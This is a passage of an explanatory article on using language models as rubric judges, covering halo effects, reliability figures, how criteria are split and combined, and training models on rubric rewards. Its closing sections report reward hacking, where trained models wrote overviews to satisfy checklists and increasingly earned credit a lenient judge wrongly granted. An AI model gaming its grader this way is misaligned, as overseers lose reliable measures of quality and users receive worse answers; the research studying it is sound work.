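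Correlated criteria can still affect decisions separately. Asthana and colleagues accepted a report only if it passed at least 80% of about 15 task-specific checks, averaged at least 2.5 on the five criteria and had no zeros. Among the rejected reports that had passed enough checks, 12 scored below 2 on exactly one criterion: execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Neither rigour nor relevance was ever the only low score. The researchers argue that these two criteria are still informative because their scores correlate with acceptance. But some correlation is expected, because acceptance depends partly on those scores.

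### Looking for the halo

To find a halo effect, researchers have to allow for some answers being better all round. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to do this with 12 model judges of essays. It first accounts statistically for each essay's general quality, then checks whether the remaining differences in the essay's scores are correlated. If a judge's mark for organisation is unexpectedly high whenever its mark for grammar is, general quality can't be the reason.

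These leftover correlations averaged 0.26 across the model judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Among trained human raters, they were near zero (0.00 to 0.07) for one set of essays but reached 0.26 for another. However, the models had scored different traits from the people. When the models scored the same traits, their correlations were lower than the people's. Model judges therefore seem to have some halo effect, but not clearly more than trained people do.

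The raw correlations were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79 for the models, and mostly reflected real differences between the essays. The same caution applies to *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), which includes a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Scores for correctness, completeness and style followed one factor closely, conciseness had its own factor, and safety was hardly related to the rest. GPT-4o may have marked stylish answers as more correct than they were. But stronger models tend to write answers that are more correct and better presented, and the factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

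### Experts, crowd workers and models

Comparing several groups of judges on the same texts is more informative, because the texts' real qualities are then the same for everyone. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, did this with 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each one from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

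- coherence: whether the sentences build on one another
- consistency: whether the source article supports every statement
- fluency: whether each sentence is well formed
- relevance: whether the summary selects the important content.

The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the scores on each pair of criteria matched. Alpha is 1 if the two scores are always the same, about 0 if they match as often as they would by chance, and negative if they match less often than that.

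The experts' scores for coherence correlated with those for relevance (0.52), and consistency with fluency (0.43), while all other pairs had slightly negative correlations. The crowd workers hardly separated the criteria, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.57 for every pair. Their scores barely agreed with the experts' on coherence and relevance, and had negative agreement on consistency and fluency. One would expect these results if the crowd workers were scoring the same general impression four times.

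Two model judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did but grouped them differently. Gemma's closest pair was coherence and fluency (0.53), which the experts' ratings put in different groups. Its scores for consistency and fluency, which the experts' ratings paired, matched much less often than chance (−0.42). Qwen's consistency scores were distinct from its scores for the other three criteria.

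These patterns don't necessarily show which criteria each judge considers similar, because alpha also depends on how high the scores are. The experts gave 86% of summaries full marks for fluency and nearly always gave high marks for consistency, so the two scores often matched. But they gave about half of the summaries 3 or less for coherence. The experts' two groups may partly reflect which faults the summarising programs had. Summaries from a newer program with different faults could produce different groups even if the experts applied the criteria in the same way.

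Gemma's low fluency scores may also have a simple cause. The summaries were entirely in lower case, and the criterion included checking for capitalisation errors. Gemma matched the experts' fluency scores on only 13% of summaries, although it ranked them in a somewhat similar order. Haldar and colleagues trained simple predictors on the judges' internal activity just before they gave a score. For fluency, agreement with the experts rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen. The judges' internal activity therefore contained information about fluency that was missing from their scores.

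That internal activity also differed by criterion. The researchers looked for internal features that were active more often on good summaries than on bad ones, or the reverse. When they repeated the search on two halves of the data, the features Gemma used for the same criterion overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 62% for different criteria. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 40%. This is evidence that the models don't apply one general notion of quality to all four criteria. But the models had an advantage over the people, because the researchers asked them about one criterion at a time.

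### Reliability can come from shared mistakes

People who design exams often report a figure for *internal consistency*, which rises when candidates who do well on one question also do well on the others. Researchers have begun to use such figures for model judges. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that they can say very little about the judge. A common version is

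consistency = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of criteria and r is the average correlation between them. For the consulting rubric, n is 5 and r is 0.60, which gives a result of about 0.88. This is high, but a halo effect would raise the figure just as real quality does.

Zhu tested this with short science answers that either contained or lacked each of ten specific claims, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 answers and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. The consistency of its verdicts was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have looked about as reliable.

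In simulations with the same error rate, the figure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Claude's mistakes clustered in certain questions and answers, which improved its result by making the verdicts more alike. If the mistakes had been scattered at random, the figure would have been about 0.47.

Feuer and colleagues used a related coefficient in 2025 to compare four judges on the same benchmark, so the choice of questions couldn't explain differences between the judges. But Zhu points out that the judge with the highest coefficient may not be the most accurate, because clustered mistakes can raise the coefficient. To learn about the judge, researchers need answers whose correct verdicts are known, or they have to vary the judge or its instructions and see what changes.

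### One question at a time

Correlations can't show whether a judge can decide a criterion correctly in isolation. Researchers have studied this by comparing separate verdicts with one overall score. The separate verdicts may come from a new request for each criterion, or from a single request that lists all the criteria and asks for a verdict on each.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that the difference was large in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They used answers to 50 instructions, which had each been broken into yes-or-no questions. Experts had judged each answer on these questions and given it an overall score from 1 to 5. The table shows how well two models agreed with the experts. A value of 1 means that the model and the experts ranked every pair of answers the same way, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated.

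| What the judge was asked for | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts, one request each | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts, all in one request | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Most of the fall from 0.54 to 0.17 therefore came from asking the questions together rather than from splitting the judgment. The models leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the questions at once, but their verdicts were distributed more like the experts' when they answered each one separately.

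The smaller gap between 0.54 and 0.46 is hard to interpret because the human standard changes as well. The first row compares overall scores, and the second compares answers to the yes-or-no questions. The experts' overall scores agreed with their share of "yes" answers at only about 0.54. GPT-4o's two kinds of judgment agreed more closely, at 0.64, when it answered the questions separately.

Results for essay scoring were mixed. On a task that asked for an argument, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.44 for an overall score and between 0.36 and 0.50 for five separate traits. On two tasks about a text that students had read, agreement was higher for the overall score than for the traits, at 0.70 versus 0.63 to 0.67 on one and 0.63 versus 0.52 to 0.61 on the other. Huynh and colleagues suggest that scoring traits separately helped on the argument task because its overall rubric was unusually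 complicated. These comparisons are rough because the overall and trait scores came from different collections with somewhat different criteria.

Other studies suggest that newer models are better at judging several criteria at once. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tests models as judges of answers about images. GPT-4o did worse on every measure when it judged all the criteria in one request. Nearly every model also became less sensitive to trade-offs between criteria, but GPT-5 was an exception on reasoning tasks.

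Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both arrangements with three recent models on nine sets of human-labelled answers. Some numbers changed, but the main conclusions about how well the models compared with cheaper judges and how similar their errors were stayed the same. The drop to 0.17 may therefore be specific to particular models and instructions rather than a general effect of listing criteria together.

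### What to split

Judges can also split the material they are judging. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported.

In one version, the judge listed the claims in the candidate and checked each against the reference. In another, it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the candidate covered them. In a third, it judged the candidate as a whole. The table shows each version's accuracy on ambiguous factual questions, where half of the candidates were complete and the rest contained only about half of the required information.

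| Judge | Split the candidate | Holistic judgment | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 72% | 93% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55% | 70% | 87% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims worked badly for incomplete answers because every claim in them can be true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of incomplete answers with this method, but 87% when it started from the reference, which gave it a list of what the answer should contain. On questions that invite common misconceptions, splitting the candidate was at least as accurate as a holistic judgment for all four judges tested. Checking claims one by one is well suited to those questions because the judge has to find a false claim.

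A rubric with a criterion for each required fact works like the split reference, so these results support such rubrics when the list of facts is right. Deciding on the list is harder. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine that had originally been labelled incomplete. One of these gave "December 6, 1865" as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, but the reference also covered when Congress passed it.

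By Zhang's own labels, splitting the candidate became the most accurate method and splitting the reference the least accurate, though they differed by only three or four answers out of 60. The judges' verdicts stayed the same, but the standard for how much information an answer needed, the subject of Grice's first maxim of Quantity, had changed.

### Where splitting helped

In *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), judges were more consistent when they scored replies on separate criteria than when they gave one overall mark. The study used 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, each with about 13 yes-or-no criteria written by a language model. Three judges from different companies scored replies from 16 models. When each judge gave a reply a single mark from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most ranked only seven of the 16 models in the same position. With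 the yes-or-no criteria, they agreed on 14.

They agreed on all 16 after the researchers removed about a third of the criteria, including those that every model passed, those that every model failed and those that favoured the worst model over the two best. The researchers chose what to remove by looking at the same judges and models, so the figure of 14 is better evidence than the figure of 16.

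Malaquias Junior and colleagues showed the judges all the criteria for a conversation in one request, an arrangement that had worked very badly for Huynh and colleagues. Before Malaquias Junior's team removed any criteria, the three judges agreed unanimously on 88% of the individual verdicts. But the team was ranking models, and each model's score combined thousands of verdicts, so many individual mistakes could cancel out. A method can therefore rank models consistently and still be unreliable about which of two answers to one question is better, which is the kind of comparison that training relies on.

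Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. On all seven sets with graded criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch examined, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When one of the cheaper judges was wrong but very confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) compares a model's judgments with people's. A small Llama model judged search results on four criteria instead of giving one verdict on relevance. On one measure, its ranking of search systems was closer to the ranking based on human judgments than that of any other entry in a competition. The model was more lenient than the people, but being lenient towards every system need not change their order.

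The wording of the criteria also matters, and instructions that work for an overall score can fail for separate ones. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave models either a short instruction or the full scoring guide. For a single overall score, the full guide raised Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with people from 0.53 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For six separate traits on other essays, the full guide, which had a paragraph for each of five levels of each trait, lowered agreement from 0.32 to 0.24. Huynh and colleagues had more success with three sample essays and some context, which raised GPT-4o's agreement on separate traits in their argument task to between 0.47 and 0.55.

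Results also depend on how researchers combine the verdicts before comparing them with an overall score. For the yes-or-no questions, Huynh and colleagues counted the share of "yes" answers, which gives a trivial requirement the same weight as an essential one. For essays, they counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. One misjudged trait could therefore prevent a better essay from being counted as better.

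### The easiest and hardest criteria

A criterion is easiest to judge alone when an explicit, recognisable part of the answer can satisfy it. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), models agreed fairly well on whether an answer refused a request for violent content. Claude's low error rate on the science answers suggests that specific facts are also easy to judge alone. However, it accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing, often when the answer had a similar-sounding sentence instead, but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A criterion such as "names the main side effect" is therefore easier to pass by mistake than to fail by mistake.

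A judge can look for grammar errors sentence by sentence, but it also has to decide how many errors a 3 out of 5 allows, which depends on what the raters expect of the writers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on a set of essays by people learning English, three language models gave the same mark as the human raters only 14%, 30% and 15% of the time, while one rater matched the others 51% of the time. Kucia and colleagues found that models marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did, but consistently enough that developers can measure the harshness with a few human-marked essays and correct for it. The harshness also matters less when developers only need to know which of two answers is better.

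Judgments on criteria that depend on the reader or the situation are harder to correct. Models agreed only weakly on cultural sensitivity, and their interpretations varied with the language of the conversation. In the Reddit audit, people accepted a model's verdicts on relevance less often than on any other maxim. A fixed adjustment can't correct these verdicts if the judge doesn't know what the person wanted.

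Some criteria, such as the rule that a referral to a doctor shouldn't be buried in other text, also require the judge to read the whole answer. So does completeness when the rubric just says "complete". A rubric writer can replace that word with a list of facts that are each easy to check, but must then decide, before seeing any answers, which facts the question calls for.

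## Can separate verdicts be added up?

Even if a rubric lists the right facts and the judge makes no mistakes, the usual weighted sum can give a dangerous answer the same score as a safe one. Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together, and the combination is dangerous. One answer is polished but omits the danger, and the other gives only a warning.

| Criterion | Points | Polished answer | Bare warning |
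|---|---|---|---|
| States the dangerous interaction | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains each drug's purpose | 2 | yes | no |
| Advises asking a pharmacist | 2 | yes | no |
| Has a clear layout | 1 | yes | no |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A larger weight on stating the danger would break the tie. If it were worth 20 points, the polished answer would score 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 and the bare warning 0.8. When one criterion outweighs all the others combined, every answer that meets it beats every answer that doesn't. But whatever the weights are, the polished answer still gains points for its clear layout, just as an answer with poor advice gained points for brevity under the ibuprofen rubric.

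### What a weighted sum assumes

Decision theorists have worked out when adding up separate merits is legitimate. Smith and Dyer give the standard definition of preferential independence in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021). Divide the criteria into two groups, G and H, and take two answers that have the same verdicts on H. G is preferentially independent of H if the preference between the two answers stays the same whatever verdicts on H they share:

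if (x, h) ≿ (y, h) for one set of verdicts h, then (x, h′) ≿ (y, h′) for every other set h′

Here x and y are the two answers' verdicts on G, and ≿ means "is at least as good as". The criteria are *mutually* preferentially independent if this condition holds however we divide them into two groups.

A weighted sum always has this property, because the shared verdicts add the same number of points to both answers and cancel out. Conversely, if there are at least three attributes and they are mutually preferentially independent, some sum ranks the options correctly. Smith and Dyer cite Gérard Debreu's work from 1960 and a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa for this theorem. However, Gonzales points out that the standard theories exclude cases where some of the variables are discrete. So for yes-or-no criteria, a sum requires independence, but independence may not guarantee that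 a suitable sum exists.

Helpfulness can easily break the assumption, because extra detail helps only if it is true and relevant. Suppose two answers give the same advice, one in detail and the other briefly. A reader may prefer the detailed answer if the advice is right, but is better off with the brief one if the advice is wrong, because a detailed explanation makes bad advice more convincing. A sum with fixed weights can't rank the answers correctly in both cases, because detail would need more weight than brevity when the advice is right and less when it is wrong.

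Even when independence holds, it is easy to choose the wrong numbers. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, its level of consumption and the square root of its length in years. These preferences satisfy independence, and adding logarithms would represent them correctly. But an analyst who asks about each attribute separately will probably get a different sum. Asked which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally say 0.6. The correct halfway point for the sum is about 0.45, because starting from a life of 50 years, this person would give up 40 years to raise its quality from 0.2 to 0.45, and also 40 years to raise it from 0.45 to 1. A similar problem arises when a judge can award half marks, since a half-met criterion isn't necessarily worth half the points.

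Rubric writers rarely ask about such trade-offs. For their weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights by hand, giving 1 to "essential" criteria, 0.7 to "important" ones and 0.3 to "optional" ones. With these weights, meeting four optional criteria more than makes up for missing an essential one.

The weights may also not have the effect their author intended. Fan and colleagues show that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally when a judge gives graded scores. For example, meeting one criterion might raise the judge's score for it from 0.1 to 0.9, while meeting another raises its score only from 0.4 to 0.6. The first criterion then counts four times as much as the second. Counting yes-or-no verdicts instead removes this difference but leaves many answers tied.

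### Required criteria and interactions

A simple remedy is to make the warning about the two medicines a required criterion. The polished answer then scores 0, while the bare warning still scores 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which the reward falls to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more.

An *interaction term* is more flexible, because it lets the value of one criterion depend on the verdict on another. Let d be 1 if the answer states the danger and 0 if it doesn't, and let p, a and l do the same for the drugs' purposes, the advice to ask a pharmacist and the layout. One possible score is

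score = (5d + 2pd + ld + 3a − ad) ÷ 10

The product pd is 1 only if the answer both states the danger and explains the drugs' purposes, so the explanation, like the layout, earns points only alongside the warning. The advice to ask a pharmacist is worth 2 points if the answer states the danger and 3 if it doesn't, because a reader who hasn't been warned depends on the pharmacist to mention the danger. A complete answer still scores 1 and the bare warning still scores 0.5, but the polished answer now scores 0.3.

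The required criterion can't capture this last distinction, because every answer that omits the danger scores 0, including one that sends the reader to a pharmacist who could save their life.

Multiplying separate verdicts instead of adding them doesn't necessarily help. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot show that any additive score can be rewritten as a product that ranks the options in the same order. For instance, a score that halves with each missed criterion ranks answers by how many criteria they miss, just as an equally weighted sum does. Multiplication changes which kinds of rankings are possible only when a factor can be zero, as when an answer fails a required criterion.

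*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* tests a compromise between adding up verdicts and treating prerequisites as strict requirements. Its method marks which criteria depend on others. HealthBench rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria and 10.9 of these dependencies. When an answer fails a prerequisite, the criterion that depends on it keeps 60% or 20% of its credit, depending on how strong the dependency is. Some criteria, such as a penalty for giving medical advice without mentioning uncertainty, count only when the situation they cover arises.

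The researchers trained two small models with each kind of reward and averaged their scores on medical, legal and writing tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict requirements | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Partial discounts | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict requirements did worse than the plain sum, probably because when a judge wrongly fails a prerequisite, a strict rule also removes the credit for everything that depends on it. It also mattered which criteria were linked. Qwen's medical score was 62.9 with the real links, 56.7 with a plain sum, and 55.8 when the links were rearranged at random.

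The researchers got more than half of the improvement with a plain sum by writing the conditions into the criteria themselves. For example, a criterion might ask for an explanation only if the main advice is right. This raised the average for the two models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for partial discounts. Criteria reworded this way are harder to check separately, since the judge has to consider the prerequisite as well. The discounts can only lower a criterion's value, so they can reduce the value of an explanation when the warning is missing, but they can't make the advice to ask a pharmacist more valuable.

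### How criteria make up for one another

*Compensation* occurs when an answer makes up for points lost on one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures how easily this happens with medical rubrics. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. They compared a plain sum with a version that grouped the same criteria and awarded a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it.

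| Edit | Change under a plain sum | Change with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Even so, under the plain sum, an answer could lose its most important recommendation, gain a passing mention of something else, and get a higher reward.

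Grouping reduces the incentive to collect easy points. Suppose the rubric for the two medicines puts the warning and the advice to ask a pharmacist in one group worth 7 points, and the drugs' purposes and the layout in another worth 3. A model gives the warning in 10% of its answers and never mentions a pharmacist. Adding the advice to every answer would raise the average reward by 0.2 under the plain sum but by only 0.07 with groups, because the grouped advice earns points only in the 10% of answers that also give the warning.

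The scores depend on how the writer groups the criteria. With this grouping, the polished answer gets 0.3, but the bare warning gets 0 because it doesn't complete either group. If the warning has a group to itself and the other three criteria share one, both answers score 0.5 again.

The same researchers trained models with several versions of the reward. A language model then scored the trained models on *coverage*, using rubrics like those used in training, and on *appropriateness*, using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on.

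| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped criteria, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the appropriateness the model had lost under the plain sum, and a single overall mark recovered slightly more. Changing the weights didn't help. But every trained model in the table remained far below the untrained one, so the plain sum explains only part of the loss. With grouping, a high score in one group can still offset a low score in another, because the method adds up the groups' points.

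All-or-nothing verdicts probably did not account for the difference. The researchers' own method, which also rewrote each group as a single description, scored 36.8 for appropriateness, and a version that allowed partial credit scored 36.3. In science, where many criteria require a derivation, not just a mention, combining the original criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost.

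### One overall mark can hide the weights

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation*. They got their best results with *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge receives the criteria with labels such as "essential" and gives one overall mark. Such a judge can give little credit for a clear layout when an answer omits a danger.

They compared the two and concluded that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding, because the alternative also had the judge give one mark out of ten instead of several yes-or-no verdicts. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench questions, removing the importance labels made little difference. The score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were still useful.

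A single mark doesn't show how the judge weighed one criterion against another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about how to get to campus. The rubric has four criteria: naming two ways to travel, mentioning the cost, recommending a single option, and using no more than 12 words. A longer answer meets the first two, and a shorter answer meets the last two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. A rubric that allows both sets of weights doesn't determine a winner, so a judge who picks one has added an assumption.

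Pan and colleagues tested whether judges do this even when told not to. For each of five criteria, they told six models which of two answers was better, or that the two were equal. The instructions were to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and not to count which answer led on more criteria. All six models got every clear case right. When each answer was better on at least one criterion, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the two swapped places, that answer led on more criteria. The models therefore behaved as if all the criteria had equal weights.

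Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't replace a trade-off rule that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol compared actual answers under a rubric with no such rule, it named a winner without stating its assumption in about 30% of 400 conflicts.

Pan and colleagues also looked at people who had scored answers on separate criteria and given an overall preference. When a person's own scores put one answer ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, their overall preference, if they had one, went against those scores only 0.6% of the time. The figure rose to 28.8% when the researchers replaced the person's scores with the average of other people's. A halo effect may explain part of the close agreement with people's own scores, but the rise shows that a rule for combining verdicts can work well with a person's own verdicts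 and still fail with other people's.

### Signs of one quality, or separate goods?

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a rubric as a kind of exam. Examiners use item response theory to estimate a candidate's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the researchers' version, called Rubric Response Theory, the candidate is an answer and the ability is its overall quality, z. The chance that it meets a criterion is

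P = F(a × (z − b))

Here b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts a and b from the question and the criterion's wording. The reward is the value of z that best fits the pattern of verdicts, with extreme values treated as unlikely. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards.

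This theory of helpfulness differs from the one behind a points system, which treats criteria as separate goods. In a points system, the warning about the two medicines deserves points because the reader needs it. If the criteria are signs of one underlying quality, the warning deserves points as evidence about the answer as a whole. If careful and careless answers mention the danger equally often, the warning is almost no evidence of quality and should hardly affect the estimate, even if it saves lives. A clear layout might count for more because good answers tend to have one.

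The theories also differ on what happens when someone changes one feature of a poor answer. Adding the warning makes the answer more useful, but adding technical terms may only make it look more expert, because the terms are a sign of knowledge the writer doesn't have. Real rubrics can contain both kinds of criteria.

The formula doesn't always show which theory is behind it. If F is the logistic curve, ranking answers by estimated quality gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted sum in which each criterion's weight is its value of a. Yazdani and colleagues used the curve of the normal distribution instead, which lets difficulty affect the order too. Their model also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion, which may be false for a word limit if the best answers tend to be long.

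Models trained with Rubric Response Theory met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria, averaged over four collections of questions, than models trained with a plain sum. The researchers ran each training condition only once. They also measured success by the share of criteria met, which treats each criterion as valuable on its own. The result therefore shows that the method helps models meet criteria, but not that helpfulness is a single quality.

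The researchers got more direct evidence by hiding the verdict on one criterion and trying to predict it from the others. Given one answer that met the hidden criterion and one that didn't, their method rated the one that met it higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging the other verdicts worked equally well on this test. So the criteria have something in common, but most verdicts also depend on something specific to the criterion or on errors by the judge.

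### When simple sums work

Simple sums have a good record in prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies that compared formulas with human judgment. In one, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants to a psychology department at the University of Oregon had a correlation of 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. Equal weights also beat the average judge in the other four comparisons Dawes listed.

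Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it. The exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. This may be why removing importance labels had so little effect for Gunjal and colleagues. They also found that an overall mark beat a sum. This doesn't contradict Dawes, because his judges had to combine numbers on unrelated scales, such as a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, while a language model judging an answer can read the answer itself.

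A sum can work well even when the true value isn't a sum. In one of Dawes's studies, the experimenters gave ellipses a value of ij + jk + ik, where the letters stand for size, elongation and greyness. Every term is an interaction between two properties, and the formula violates preferential independence. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three properties correlated at 0.97 with the true values. Dawes explained that sums work when a higher value on each measure predicts a better outcome whatever the other measures are. A sum can therefore be useful even when independence fails, because the cases it gets badly wrong may be rare.

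Training can make those cases common, because it changes a model's answers to raise their score. If the model can mention a pharmacist more easily than it can work out that two medicines interact, it will tend to earn the points for mentioning a pharmacist first. A sum that predicts quality well among ordinary answers may then stop doing so.

Selecting for a high total can also make measures negatively correlated among the selected cases, which makes sums less robust. Dawes noted this correlation among people a university accepts, because someone admitted with low test scores usually has something else in their favour. In the rubric for the two medicines, an answer can score exactly 0.5 only by stating the danger and nothing else, or by including everything except the danger. Among answers with that score, those that meet the other criteria always omit the danger.

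Dawes's finding is therefore most relevant when a rubric ranks answers that nobody wrote to satisfy it. It applies more safely to training if models can't meet the criteria without providing what the reader needs, and if failing one criterion doesn't destroy the value of the rest. Unlike the answer about the two medicines, a holiday packing list comes close to meeting these conditions, because the raincoat is still useful if the list leaves out a toothbrush.

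## What happens when a model is trained on a rubric?

Training on a rubric improves a model by most measures, at least at first. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. Their best rubric reward produced gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over a plain 1-to-10 rating, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

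In a further experiment, they trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

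Much of the improvement came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. Giving the judge a reference answer without any rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added about 4 more.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in training and also graded the HealthBench answers. Some of the HealthBench gain may therefore come from answers that score higher with this judge without being better. The gain on multiple-choice questions doesn't have this weakness, because those questions have an answer key.

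Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried rubrics on everyday requests in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had four small models write answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, then listed the ways an answer to each instruction could fail and turned each list into a weighted checklist. It also scored pairs of answers from Qwen2.5 7B on every item, with help from short programs for items such as whether a particular word appears. The researchers then trained the 7B model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average.

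They compared the checklist with several other rewards. One came from the same large judge without a checklist, and another from Skywork, a reward model that other developers had trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
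| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The checklist was the only reward that improved the model on all five tests. The first three tests use instructions with explicit requirements, like those in a checklist. The last two use more general requests, and Skywork did better than the checklist on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad.

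Early in this work, the models sometimes exploited the checklists by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight. It required an answer to address the request directly, without "excessive or off-topic information", and to suit the context. The criterion covers much of Grice's maxim of Relation and his second maxim of Quantity, and a model can't meet it by inserting a phrase. The researchers didn't measure how much it helped.

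### When the judge gives too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI team that included Gunjal later examined what goes wrong (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A panel of three stronger models that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

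On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched the panel majority's 92% of the time in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its wrong verdicts were too generous.

To see what the models were learning, the researchers compared answers from every 25th training step. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had just started to accept, and calculated how many of these new credits the panel rejected:

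exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most new credits were for criteria that, according to the panel, the answers didn't meet. The medical experiment gave a similar result with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so small model size alone doesn't explain the result.

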